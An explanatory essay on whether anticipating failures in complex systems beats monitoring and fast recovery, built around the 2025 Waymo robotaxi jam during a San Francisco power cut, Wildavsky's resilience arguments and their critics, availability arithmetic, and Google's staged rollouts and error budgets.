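# Predicting failures in complex systems, and whether monitoring with fast response works better than anticipation

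## What is being asked: predicting failures, preventing them and recovering from them

Large technical systems such as cloud computing services, power grids and fleets of driverless cars sometimes fail in ways that surprise the people who run them. Engineers and social scientists have argued for decades about how to respond. Some hold that forecasting such failures is mostly wasted effort, and that safety comes from quickly noticing trouble and recovering from it. Others reply that people could have found most serious failures in advance, or that a few systems are too dangerous for either approach. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers have limited time, and looking for possible failures reduces the time left for alarms, drills and spare capacity.

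### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. The company had added these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

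Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which some later accounts misreported as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

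In the jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing held by city supervisors. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

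A taxi fleet like this is a complex system, meaning that its parts interact in so many ways that nobody can derive its behaviour from the parts alone. It is also a sociotechnical system, made up of technology and the people and organisations that build, run and use it. Nothing in Waymo's account points to a broken part. The cars recognised the dark signals, sent requests in uncertain cases and waited for answers, all as their designers intended. The jam was an emergent failure, meaning that it arose from the interaction of parts that each worked as intended, or nearly so. The safety researcher Richard Cook held that safety is a characteristic of systems and not of their components, and the engineer John Allspaw endorsed this view for large websites in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail*.

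Human attention ran out. In Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), software engineer Lorin Hochstein called the case a classic example of saturation, which occurs when a system reaches the limit of some resource and can no longer keep up with demand. Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Hochstein pointed out that a company cannot add more people on demand the way it rents more computers.

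Saturation tends to arrive suddenly. Suppose the operators can answer 60 requests a minute. When 50 arrive each minute, the wait is only seconds. If demand then rises by 40%, to 70 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and the newest will wait ten minutes.

A shortage of people may not fully explain the delays. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue could have added to them. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which operators freed them may have mattered. SFCTA recorded that Waymo later told the supervisors it had set up a kind of triage for operational problems. This fits Smith's suggestion but doesn't confirm it. Hochstein was more struck that the checks Waymo had added to make the cars safer had created a new way for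 the fleet to fail.

### Three things that "predicting a failure" can mean

Whether anyone could have predicted the jam depends on how specific the prediction has to be. It might give only the frequency of failures, name a kind of failure, or describe this particular failure.

Forecasts of how often failures will occur are the oldest and most mathematical kind. In *An Introduction to Dependability*, Patterson (2002) calculates the failure rate of a disk system with one controller, one power supply, one fan, one cable and five disks. He converts the manufacturers' figures for each part's average hours to failure into rates and adds them, which gives 18 failures per million hours, or about one every 55,555 hours. The sum is valid only if the parts fail independently, and Patterson warns that they often don't. For example, when a fan fails, the heat shortens the life of nearby parts. He concludes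 that such figures are useful for comparing designs but not for predicting what an operator will see in practice.

The independence assumption failed in San Francisco, where one fire darkened many signals at once. Requests that usually trickled in arrived together, and an average over ordinary days would not have predicted this. The arithmetic was also developed for hardware, and software services that run across many networked computers fail for very different reasons, according to AWS's *Distributed system availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business. The dispute about frequency is therefore about how well a past rate applies to a system that keeps changing. Even a correct rate can only help a company decide how much spare capacity to pay for, not help engineers work out what to fix.

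Predicting the kind of failure takes less calculation and more knowledge of past cases. In January 2026, the day after a large outage at the American telephone company Verizon, Hochstein published predictions on Surfing Complexity about what any eventual report would contain. Verizon had released no details, and he had never worked in telecoms. He predicted that planned maintenance would be a contributing factor, because it had been one in the last four major telecom outages he had read about. He also expected saturation to have played some part, since it had in two of them. Predictions like these need no knowledge of the particular network, but they did not identify when or where Verizon's network would break.

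Smith had come closer to predicting the Waymo case. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had urged regulators and developers to plan for, among other things, "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews". That is a fair description of what happened on 20 December, though it did not specify the date or the power cut. Both sides of the larger dispute can accept that such forecasts are often right, but they disagree about how useful they are. Every system has many resources that can run out, and Hochstein observes that it is hard to imagine the circumstances that would exhaust each one. To a sceptic, "expect saturation" is therefore true but leaves the operator with an endless list. An advocate of anticipation thinks engineers can work through that list by putting each resource under heavy load and seeing what fails.

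Predicting a particular failure means describing the mechanism that will cause it in a specific system, before the failure happens. Waymo might have predicted that if a power cut darkened a third of the city's traffic signals while several hundred of its cars were out, the cars would send confirmation requests faster than remote staff could answer them, and would block streets. An engineer could have made this prediction without knowing the date or foreseeing the fire, and then checked it with a simulation or a drill.

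The two sides disagree most on this point. Sceptics say that thousands of equally plausible predictions could have been made beforehand, and that only the outcome singled this one out. Their opponents say that a competent team would have reached it by asking what happens when many cars need help at once. Rereading the case cannot easily settle the matter because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Smith called the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable" after the event, although he gave his advice about overwhelmed assistants before it.

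A repair for one particular failure may not prevent others of the same kind. After the power cut, Waymo built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. But dark signals were only one reason cars stopped in traffic. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, stalled Waymo cars added to gridlock (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

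### Anticipation, resilience and the stages of an incident

Anticipation is the strategy of identifying a possible harm and preventing it. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected trouble after it has begun, and to learn from it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made these terms standard in the debate.

Waymo tried both responding to failures and anticipating them within a week in November 2026. On the 18th, it paused its San Francisco service after its cars had jammed flooded streets. On the 23rd, it paused service from 4 AM, ahead of the next storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The early pause kept the cars out of the water, but riders lost their trips whether or not the streets on their route flooded.

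Resilience does not require anyone to predict what will go wrong. A 2024 California law requires operators of driverless cars to have a phone line by July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The line is as useful in a flood as in a power cut. Anticipation and resilience can overlap, though. Waymo's blackout marking is anticipation because it prevents a known harm, but the company built it by learning from an incident, which is part of resilience.

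An incident is an event that disrupts or degrades a service and calls for a response. It starts when the service is first affected, which for Waymo was around 5 PM, some five hours after the first signals failed. Detection means the operators learn that something is wrong, and diagnosis means they find out what. Mitigation stops the harm, whether or not anyone has understood or repaired the cause. Waymo did this mainly by suspending service at 5:55 PM. Repair makes the system work again. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out, and changed its software afterwards.

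The order is not fixed, because operators who can stop the harm at once will often do so before looking for the cause. It is also not always clear how long each step took. Waymo gave no separate times for detection and diagnosis, so the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension could have gone into noticing the problem, understanding it or deciding what to do. One of its changes was to improve detection with an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

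### Availability, and why it does not settle the choice

Engineers commonly combine prevention and recovery in a single number, availability, which is the share of time that a service works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time a system runs between one failure and the next. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average length of an incident from its start until service is restored, so it includes detection and diagnosis as well as the fixing. (Usage varies. Patterson calls the running time "mean time to failure" and keeps MTBF for running time and repair time together.)

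A service that runs for 720 hours, or 30 days, between failures and needs one hour to recover has an availability of 720 / 721, or 99.86%. The team that runs it could try to halve the recovery time or double the time between failures.

| | Time between failures | Time to repair | Availability | Failures a year | Hours down a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 720 hours | 1 hour | 99.86% | about 12 | about 12 |
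| Repair time halved | 720 hours | 30 minutes | 99.93% | about 12 | about 6 |
| Time between failures doubled | 1,440 hours | 1 hour | 99.93% | about 6 | about 6 |

The two improvements have exactly the same effect on availability. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by MTBF gives 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTBF), so only the ratio of the two times matters. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) likewise wrote in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* that a tenfold cut in repair time reduces downtime as much as a tenfold increase in the time between failures.

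On this measure alone, preventing failures and recovering from them faster are equally good. The choice must depend on what each would cost, whether it is feasible, and what kind of harm a failure does.

Candea and colleagues argued that recovery is the more feasible goal because engineers can measure repair time directly, whereas checking a claim that hardware is very reliable takes many machine-years of running. Davidovič's simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, weaken that argument by showing that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions about incidents or for spotting trends. If a team's repair time appears to have halved over a quarter, the change may be due to chance.

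Availability measures only the share of time a service is up, so it doesn't show how much harm an outage does. Candea and colleagues cited research in which users perceived websites with short, frequent outages as more available than sites with the same availability but longer, rarer outages. They were writing about internet services, where an interruption usually loses only a little work. On a road, even one short blockage may do serious harm if it delays an ambulance. The availability formula also assumes that a service is either up or down, but Patterson himself notes a third state, in which it runs badly enough to be a problem. Waymo's fleet was in that state between 5 PM and 5:55 PM, when some cars crossed dark intersections and others blocked them. Suspending the service then cut its availability to riders to zero, but it was the right decision for other road users.

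Advocates of fast response, including Brown and Patterson (2001) in *Embracing Failure*, argue that unanticipated failures are inevitable in complex systems, so effort does the most good when it speeds up detection and recovery. Their critics argue that ordinary testing and analysis could have found the faults behind most serious failures before anyone was harmed. A third group argues that some systems are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure spreads to others too fast for anyone to intervene. This group thinks people should redesign such systems or do without them when the possible harm is catastrophic.

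## The case that surprise is unavoidable and response matters most

### Wildavsky and trial without error

The best-known version of this argument grew out of a dispute about nuclear power. On 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated, Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the editor of *American Scientist* to defend his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". The accident seemed to refute the article, since more effort to remove risk might have contained the radioactive gas. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) answered that people make things safe by trying them and correcting their mistakes. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and they improve with use. A rule that allowed trials only with a guarantee against error would have stopped the steam engine.

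Wildavsky objected to prevention mainly because of the resources it consumes. People can imagine endlessly more harms than have occurred, and anyone who wants to prove that something is harmless has to rule them out one by one. He expected that small firms could not afford this and that innovation would slow. The remaining large organisations would all respond to trouble in the same way, probably late and wrongly, and prevention would have used up the resources that a good response needs. He conceded that heavy anticipation makes serious harm less likely, but argued that it also makes any harm that does get through more likely to be catastrophic.

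For energy policy, he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous threats and relying on a variety of energy sources to handle the rest. A country with several sources of power can use the others when one fails, whatever the reason. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the industry.

In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that choosing between anticipation and resilience is a matter of balance, and that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, which is roughly what happened to Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that when the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But Wildavsky admitted in the letter that the principles for striking the balance were not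 evident, and suggested only that people who trust future generations to choose wisely can leave more to resilience.

### The principles and the table in *Searching for Safety*

Nine years later, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky tried to work out when each strategy fits. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. The sociologist James Short reviewed the book at length in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). According to Short, the case for resilience rests on a principle of uncertainty, an axiom of connectedness and a rule of sacrifice.

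The principle of uncertainty is that nobody can ever be sure an action is safe. The axiom of connectedness is that safety and harm are "intertwined in the same acts and objects". A drug that cures one disease may cause another, so banning it removes both a danger and a protection. Safety measures also bring both protection and harm, as Waymo's confirmation requests did.

The rule of sacrifice is more contentious. Wildavsky argued that a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks. If the parts are shielded from danger, he wrote, "the whole will become unable to adapt to new dangers". In a competitive market, firms go bankrupt while the industry learns which methods work, so Wildavsky warned against state rescues of large firms. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky and the novelist Cormac McCarthy, recounts a parallel he drew with the ecologist C. S. Holling's finding that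 populations in harsh, variable climates absorbed extreme weather better than those in mild, steady ones. Neither example transfers easily to a hospital or a power grid. When a firm fails, its customers can usually go to another, but a patient on a ventilator cannot wait while the electricity industry learns from an outage.

Together these ideas explain why Wildavsky thought that guarding against every conceivable harm leaves people less prepared. A flood wall helps only in a flood, while money, knowledge, skilled organisations and good communications, which Wildavsky called general resources, also help in a fire or an event nobody has thought of. If a city uses them to build defences against a hundred specific dangers and a different one arrives, the defences are useless and the city has less left to respond with.

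He summed this up as "richer is safer" and compared two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the following year. But the comparison mixes the two strategies, because a rich city can afford both better hospitals and rescue crews, which are resilience, and sturdier buildings, which are anticipation. An Econlib article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cites a calculation by the writer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The same doubt applies here, because some of that income may go on safer cars and homes, which are also anticipation.

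According to the same article, anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky reduced these requirements to two, how predictable change is and how much is known about what to do, which together form a table with four cells.

| | Little knowledge of what to do | Much knowledge of what to do |
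|---|---|---|
| **Change is predictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Anticipation |
| **Change is unpredictable** | Resilience | More resilience, less anticipation |

Vaccinating children against measles belongs in the top right cell, because doctors know that the disease will return and that the vaccine works. House fires belong at the bottom right. Nobody can say where the next one will start, but crews know how to put it out, so a city relies mainly on its fire service and adds some fireproofing. An online shop belongs at the top left if it expects a rush on a certain day but doesn't know which part of its system will fail first. Short explains that Wildavsky preferred resilience in the two mixed cells because preventive action based on partial knowledge may do more harm than good, and because people lose the benefits of whatever it forbids.

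The table leaves out how severe the harm is and whether anyone could recover from it, although Wildavsky and Weiner had made recovery the deciding question in 1978. It also gives no threshold for "predictable", so two engineers could agree with every cell and still disagree about where a system belongs.

### Cook on faults that are always present

Wildavsky wrote mostly about whole societies. Richard Cook, a physician and safety researcher, reached similar conclusions about individual systems in *How Complex Systems Fail* (2000), a list of 18 short observations based on patient care.

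Because complex systems are dangerous, people surround them with defences such as backups, alarms, training and procedures. These usually work, so a single fault rarely causes a catastrophe. But a complex system always contains many latent faults, which are flaws that have not yet done harm. Since each is harmless alone, the people running the system treat it as minor. The system therefore always runs partly broken, and an accident happens when several faults combine. Cook thought it was a mistake to single out one fault afterwards as the root cause, since the accident needed all of them.

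Particular accidents are hard to predict if this account is right. A system with 20 latent faults contains 190 pairs of faults and 1,140 sets of three, and perhaps only a handful are dangerous. After an accident, reviewers nearly always find earlier near-accidents and conclude that someone should have recognised the warning. Cook considered that conclusion naive because components, people and procedures are constantly failing and being replaced.

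The same arithmetic also gives some support to the case for anticipation. If an accident requires three particular faults, repairing any one of them prevents it. Repairing one fault out of 20 eliminates 171 of the 1,140 possible sets of three, or 15%, even if the engineer doesn't know which sets are dangerous. Ordinary maintenance may therefore prevent an accident that nobody can predict.

Cook's best defence is that repairs carry their own risks. He wrote that remedies introduced after accidents "usually increase the coupling and complexity of the system", which adds latent faults and makes dangerous combinations harder to detect and block. This is more plausible when the remedy is a new automatic safeguard than when it corrects a plain mistake. Cook's list contains no data on whether teams remove faults faster than they add them.

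Cook's argument was stronger on the people who run these systems. They have to deliver the service and prevent accidents at the same time, but outsiders tend to notice only the first job in quiet periods and only the second after something has gone wrong. In Cook's view, nobody can buy safety, because operators create it continually as conditions change. To do this well, they need experience of failure so they can recognize how close they are to the limits of safe operation. They get little of that experience from a system that rarely fails.

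### Woods and Hochstein on why new surprises keep coming

Cook described faults already in a system. David Woods, a leading researcher in resilience engineering (the study of how people and organisations cope with trouble outside their plans), offered a reason why new ones keep appearing. His 2018 paper *The theory of graceful extensibility* is based on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Lorin Hochstein sets out both assumptions in *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*.

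Hochstein argues that surprise is inevitable. Designers have limited time and money, so they must choose which conditions a system will handle. Customers, staff, software and traffic then change and create conditions the designers did not choose, so even a team that foresaw every problem at launch would face new ones a year later.

Hochstein connects this to a principle from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that the more kinds of disturbance a controller has to correct, the more kinds of action it needs. For example, someone balancing a broomstick on one hand will soon drop it sideways if the hand can move only forwards and backwards. Automatic controls in software have the same weakness, since they can correct only the kinds of disturbance their designers imagined. People can revise their understanding during an incident, and Hochstein concluded that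 they can adapt where software cannot. That contrast has since weakened, and by late 2025 he was himself discussing products that use language models to diagnose and repair incidents.

Limited resources are a problem for resilience too. *Why this stuff is hard*, a set of conference slides by Hochstein, cites the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use up any spare capacity by taking on more work. A team that halves its incidents is likely to be given more services to run, leaving little of the saved time for drills. The slides describe building up capacity as "really, really hard". Woods's assumptions, if they explain why anticipation always falls short, also explain why the reserves needed for a good response tend to disappear between emergencies.

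In late 2025 Hochstein applied these ideas to large outages at Amazon's cloud business and at Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other organisations' websites. Engineers usually deal with recurring failures by adding automation that handles them. In *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage*, he argued that this automation removes a known class of failures but introduces new ones that are much rarer and can be much more severe.

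The trade may still be a good one. Suppose a service has 50 ten-minute failures a year, or 500 minutes of downtime. Automation stops them all but causes one 12-hour outage every five years. Average downtime falls to 144 minutes a year, but the worst outage is now 72 times as long, and the engineers on duty have never seen anything like it. Hochstein accepts such trades and calls protective systems "a net positive", but he complains that engineers tend to overlook the new problems their solutions add.

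Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 began in software that protects customers from malicious bots. The software crashed when a file it loads doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. The failure was hard to diagnose because the service kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file reached the network in turn. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack. Hochstein commented that even the most experienced operators take longer to deal with a complex failure that is new to them.

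That observation counts against relying on response. Engineers can often recognise a familiar failure from the shape of a graph, but with a new one they have to work out what is happening while the harm continues. Response is therefore slowest for new failures, which are the ones its advocates recommend it for.

Hochstein argues that engineers should "prepare to be surprised". He distinguishes resilience from robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand the failures its designers foresaw, and wants companies to invest in both. For resilience, he recommends spare capacity, manual controls that give engineers many ways to intervene, and the expertise to use them. In *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, he writes that engineers who understand how components interact are the most useful in harder incidents, but that the industry does not treat this knowledge as something to build deliberately.

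In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods offers NASA's Mission Control as a model for such training. Mission Control practised handling anomalies constantly in the Apollo era. The particular fault in each exercise mattered less than learning to work as a team on a problem nobody had anticipated. In *"Human error" means they don't understand how the system worked*, Hochstein writes that no action will prevent all incidents, but that an organisation can build the capacity to limit their harm if it invests time and resources beforehand.

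### Does it follow that anticipation is a poor investment?

The claim that surprises will occur does not imply that anticipation is a poor use of resources, though much of the writing on resilience treats the two claims as one. Drivers, for example, have their brakes checked even though they know they cannot foresee every accident.

*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), an engineering paper on mobile phone networks, argues that because a resilient network must cope with unanticipated events as well as anticipated ones, strategies that rely mainly on a list of foreseen threats are unlikely to succeed. This is true if success means coping with everything, but it does not show that the list takes more resources than it saves. Boin and van Eeten (2013) put the point more carefully in *The Resilient Organization*, writing that if disruptions are inevitable and surprising, resilience "promises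 to be" the more effective use of scarce resources.

Whether faster response is the better investment depends partly on what share of failures a team can list in advance. Suppose all serious failures do equal harm, and a team can spend its budget either on faster response, which would cut the harm from every failure by 30%, or on prevention, which would prevent half of the failures on its list. If 70% of next year's failures are on the list, prevention removes 35% of the harm and is the better choice, even though the other 30% of failures come as complete surprises. If only 40% are on the list, prevention removes 20% of the harm and faster response is better.

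The case against anticipation therefore needs evidence of how much harm comes from failures that nobody listed, what resources it takes to prevent the listed ones, how many new failures the safeguards cause, and how much harm a fast response can still avert. These amounts vary by field. *The Shape of Ecosystem Management to Come*, a paper on managing natural resources, states that preventing a harm often takes far fewer resources than coping with it, but adds that managers also need resilience for risks they had not considered.

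The amounts also change as a system matures. A company that has never tested its backups can probably prevent a good deal of harm cheaply. One that has already dealt with its common failures is left mostly with those that are obscure or expensive to prevent. Hochstein similarly writes that once a system reaches a certain level of reliability, its protective subsystems become the source of trouble. His argument is therefore strongest for companies like Amazon and Cloudflare, and copying their priorities would be risky for a small firm.

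Some failures are partly foreseeable. Seth Baum, in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), argued that people almost always know at least a little about a threat, and that this is usually enough for both risk analysis and resilience planning. Hochstein's own advice to expect saturation reflects this kind of partial knowledge.

Response also depends on earlier decisions, because people have to choose how much spare capacity to keep, which manual controls to build and whom to train before they know what the emergency will be. *Persistent service even in disruptive times*, an introduction to resilience engineering, states that an effective response depends on anticipating as much as possible. According to Woods in *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, resilience includes continually checking whether a system's capacity to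 adapt will be enough for future demands.

Resilience researchers, then, mainly ask people to anticipate the limits of their system, and put less weight on predicting which events will test those limits. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) distinguishes resilience management from risk management on this basis, arguing that resilience should not depend on any specific type of disruption. Waymo, for example, could have worked out how many requests its remote staff could answer in a minute, and what its cars should do above that number. Advocates of anticipation would recommend the same exercise. The two sides still disagree about how far to go beyond it in searching for the particular events and combinations of events that would push a system past each limit.

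### Short's objections

Short thought the book raised important questions, but he called its assumptions "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous". He also complained that Wildavsky had selected examples that suited his argument. For instance, Wildavsky praised older American injury law because it compensated people for proven harm case by case. He thought newer strict liability rules wasted money by trying to prevent harm in advance. Short pointed to evidence that the older law had caused much of the callousness of the 19th century.

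Later research did little to fill the gap. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) wrote in *The Rise of Resilience* that the book had won praise but inspired little empirical work. Boin and van Eeten added that observers tend to call an organisation resilient if it survives a crisis and not resilient if it doesn't. No case could count against the value of resilience on that reasoning.

The best reply is to examine how an organisation responded, not just whether it survived. Boin and van Eeten did this for the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. During the electricity crisis of 2000–2001, its markets stopped working almost overnight. Operators normally arranged only the last per cent or so of supply in real time, but now they had to find about 10,000 megawatts that way, out of a peak of 40,000. They brought analysts into the control room and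 adapted planning models to give immediate feedback. They also called power companies off the record, which was illegal, to explain how close the grid was to collapse. Blackouts were no worse in total than in earlier years.

The case shows that skilled people can improvise their way through a crisis their plans did not cover, but it isn't evidence that the organisation could have neglected anticipation. The organisation had elaborate procedures for preventing known failures and had to keep 7% of capacity in reserve at all times. Its operators also credited luck for some of their escapes. NASA had many of the same organisational strengths and still lost two space shuttles in 17 years.

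Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who receives which. People who may suffer from "the errors of others" will find little comfort in vague benefits for everyone. Trial and error also makes society safer only if companies learn from errors and act on what they learn. Short wrote that research had seldom supported the assumption that companies' short-term interests lead them to do so.

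Wildavsky partly answered this in his 1979 letter, where he wrote that the real question is who will bear which risks. Prevention also harms people. For example, if a government rejects a cheap source of energy on safety grounds, poor people pay more for power, which harms their health as well as their income. Short himself conceded that governments and unions also cut corners and serve their own interests, so giving them control does not remove the problem.

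This reply shows that both strategies hurt some people, but it doesn't justify making one group suffer for another group's experiments. When Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance, the company and its future riders stood to gain from the lesson, but the patient had never agreed to take part. An advocate of resilience could answer that firms should have to compensate people hurt by their errors. Compensation works less well when the harm is death, which is one reason the argument for resilience is more convincing for websites than for vehicles.

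Another objection, from Short, is that Wildavsky undervalued basic science. Wildavsky wanted people to learn mainly from using technology, but when experience fails to predict what will happen next, the reason may be that nobody has a good theory yet. In that case, society should put more effort into basic research and less into trial and error.

Wildavsky could reply that his own list of general resources included knowledge, and that his table already allows for scientific progress. As researchers learn to predict and treat a hazard, it moves towards the cell where he recommended anticipation. He could add that theory has limits in complex systems. But some theory applies even there. The arithmetic of queues, for instance, holds whatever caused the requests. Short's objection is therefore right about many individual mechanisms, even if no theory will ever predict how a whole fleet or cloud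 service behaves.

Short's most damaging objection is to Wildavsky's reading of the historical record. Wildavsky observed that society kept getting safer despite constant new hazards, and inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short answered that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered. He also argued that better health owed much to public monitoring of disease and exposure, and doubted that this monitoring would have existed without governments that did more to anticipate harm than Wildavsky wanted.

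Monitoring is part of both anticipation and response. Officials who count disease cases detect harm that has already begun, which is the start of a response. They then use the counts to prevent further cases, and Short credits such discoveries with improving both strategies.

Still, prevention accounts for much of the historical gain in safety. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky used death rates to show how much safer life had become. In their figures, typhoid killed 26.7 of every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the 20th century and 0.1 in 1950, while diphtheria fell from 32.7 to 0.3. Clean water did much to end typhoid, as vaccination did for diphtheria. Aaron Wildavsky could answer that such diseases belong in the one cell of his table where he recommended anticipation, because doctors knew what to expect and what to do. That answer fits his table but weakens his view that resilience is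 usually better, since some of the century's largest gains in safety came from the cell he treated as the exception.

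## How fast detection and recovery work in software operations

Engineers who run large online services have gone further than most in putting resilience into practice. Unlike engineers who build physical structures such as bridges, they can release a change, watch its effects and reverse it within minutes. Much of the published guidance comes from Google, where site reliability engineers look after the live services.

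### What happens when a release goes wrong

Suppose an online shop releases a new checkout page that fails for some customers. The team may not notice if it only monitors the servers, which can run normally while customers are unable to pay. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* therefore recommends measuring a service in terms that matter to its users. A common measure is the share of requests that succeed. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% success can fail 250 of them and still meet the target.

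Monitoring software compares these measures with thresholds that engineers have chosen. Google allows three kinds of output. A page is an urgent alert, usually sent to someone's phone, that a person must act on immediately. A ticket needs action within a few days, and a log entry is kept in case someone needs it later. Google warns against emailing alerts in the hope that somebody will spot the important ones, because people eventually ignore the emails.

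Pages go to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Google found that a team needs at least eight people to share this duty without fatigue. It expects at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, since each takes time to fix and write up. Many small companies can't spare eight engineers, so fast response is not necessarily the cheaper option.

Most of Google's incidents begin with a release of new software or new settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. After many such outages, Google assumes every release may contain a bug (Hilton, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, 2017). Its engineers therefore use a staged rollout, in which they first send a small share of the traffic to the new version, called the canary, and compare its errors with those of the old version. They measure the two versions separately because the overall error rate can stay low even when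 the new version fails often. If the new version fails 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is just 1%.

If the canary does clearly worse, engineers can limit the harm by rolling the service back to its last good version. If they built the new checkout page with a feature flag, a switch that turns one feature on or off, they can disable only that page. Google advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward", since a rollback may take minutes while a diagnosis can take hours.

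The engineers then write a report, called a postmortem, on what happened and what to change. Google wants these reports to be blameless, meaning that the writers assume their colleagues made sensible choices with the information they had, and look for changes to the tools and design that would make the mistake harder to repeat. Google also warns, much as Cook did, that a team with few incidents gets out of practice and may turn a short outage into a long one, so it recommends regular drills with imaginary outages.

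### How much harm a staged rollout avoids

Engineers can compare failures of different sizes by multiplying the share of traffic affected by the number of minutes the failure lasts. Suppose a release breaks every request it handles. If it receives 1% of traffic for five minutes, the harm equals 0.05 minutes of total outage. If the team sends it all traffic and takes an hour to remove it, the harm equals 60 minutes of total outage, or 1,200 times as much.

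| Full-traffic minutes of harm | Removed after 5 minutes | Removed after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| **1% of traffic** | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **All traffic** | 5 | 60 |

The smaller audience reduces the harm by a factor of 100, and the faster response reduces it by a factor of 12. Most of the saving comes from a precaution the team took before it knew anything was wrong. Lebrero notes in *Testing or Monitoring?* that a team releasing to 1% of traffic has about 100 times as long to detect a fault. A staged rollout is therefore partly anticipation, although it doesn't require anyone to list the possible faults.

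The example assumes the fault is visible within five minutes. A service with 2.5 million requests a day gets about 1,740 a minute, so a 1% canary gets about 17. If the new version fails 20% of them, the team will see three or four errors a minute and can act quickly. If it fails one request in 1,000, the canary will produce about one error an hour, and the team will probably widen the release before noticing the fault.

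Some faults don't show up in a small trial. For example, performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet time of day is likely to miss them. A longer trial catches more faults, but as Google points out, a company that releases 20 times a day cannot watch each new version for a week.

Companies also have to use canary releases consistently. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses a canary for over 80% of all service releases and over 95% of those for its most critical services.

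### Error budgets

Developers and reliability engineers often disagree about how much caution a release needs, because managers judge developers by how quickly they deliver new features and reliability engineers by how well the service runs. Google settles the argument with an error budget, which is an agreed amount of permitted failure.

The product's managers first set a target for the share of requests that should succeed. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the error budget is the remaining 0.1%, equivalent to a complete outage of 43.2 minutes at steady traffic. Developers can keep releasing changes while any of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they stop all changes except urgent security and bug fixes until the service is back within budget or a new period begins. Failures that the developers did not cause, such as a network outage, also count against the budget.

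In the example above, the hour-long failure would use more than the whole month's budget. The failure in the staged release would use about 0.1% of it, so the team could release 864 equally bad versions in a month and still meet the target. A team that limits and reverses its mistakes this well can therefore release more often with less testing.

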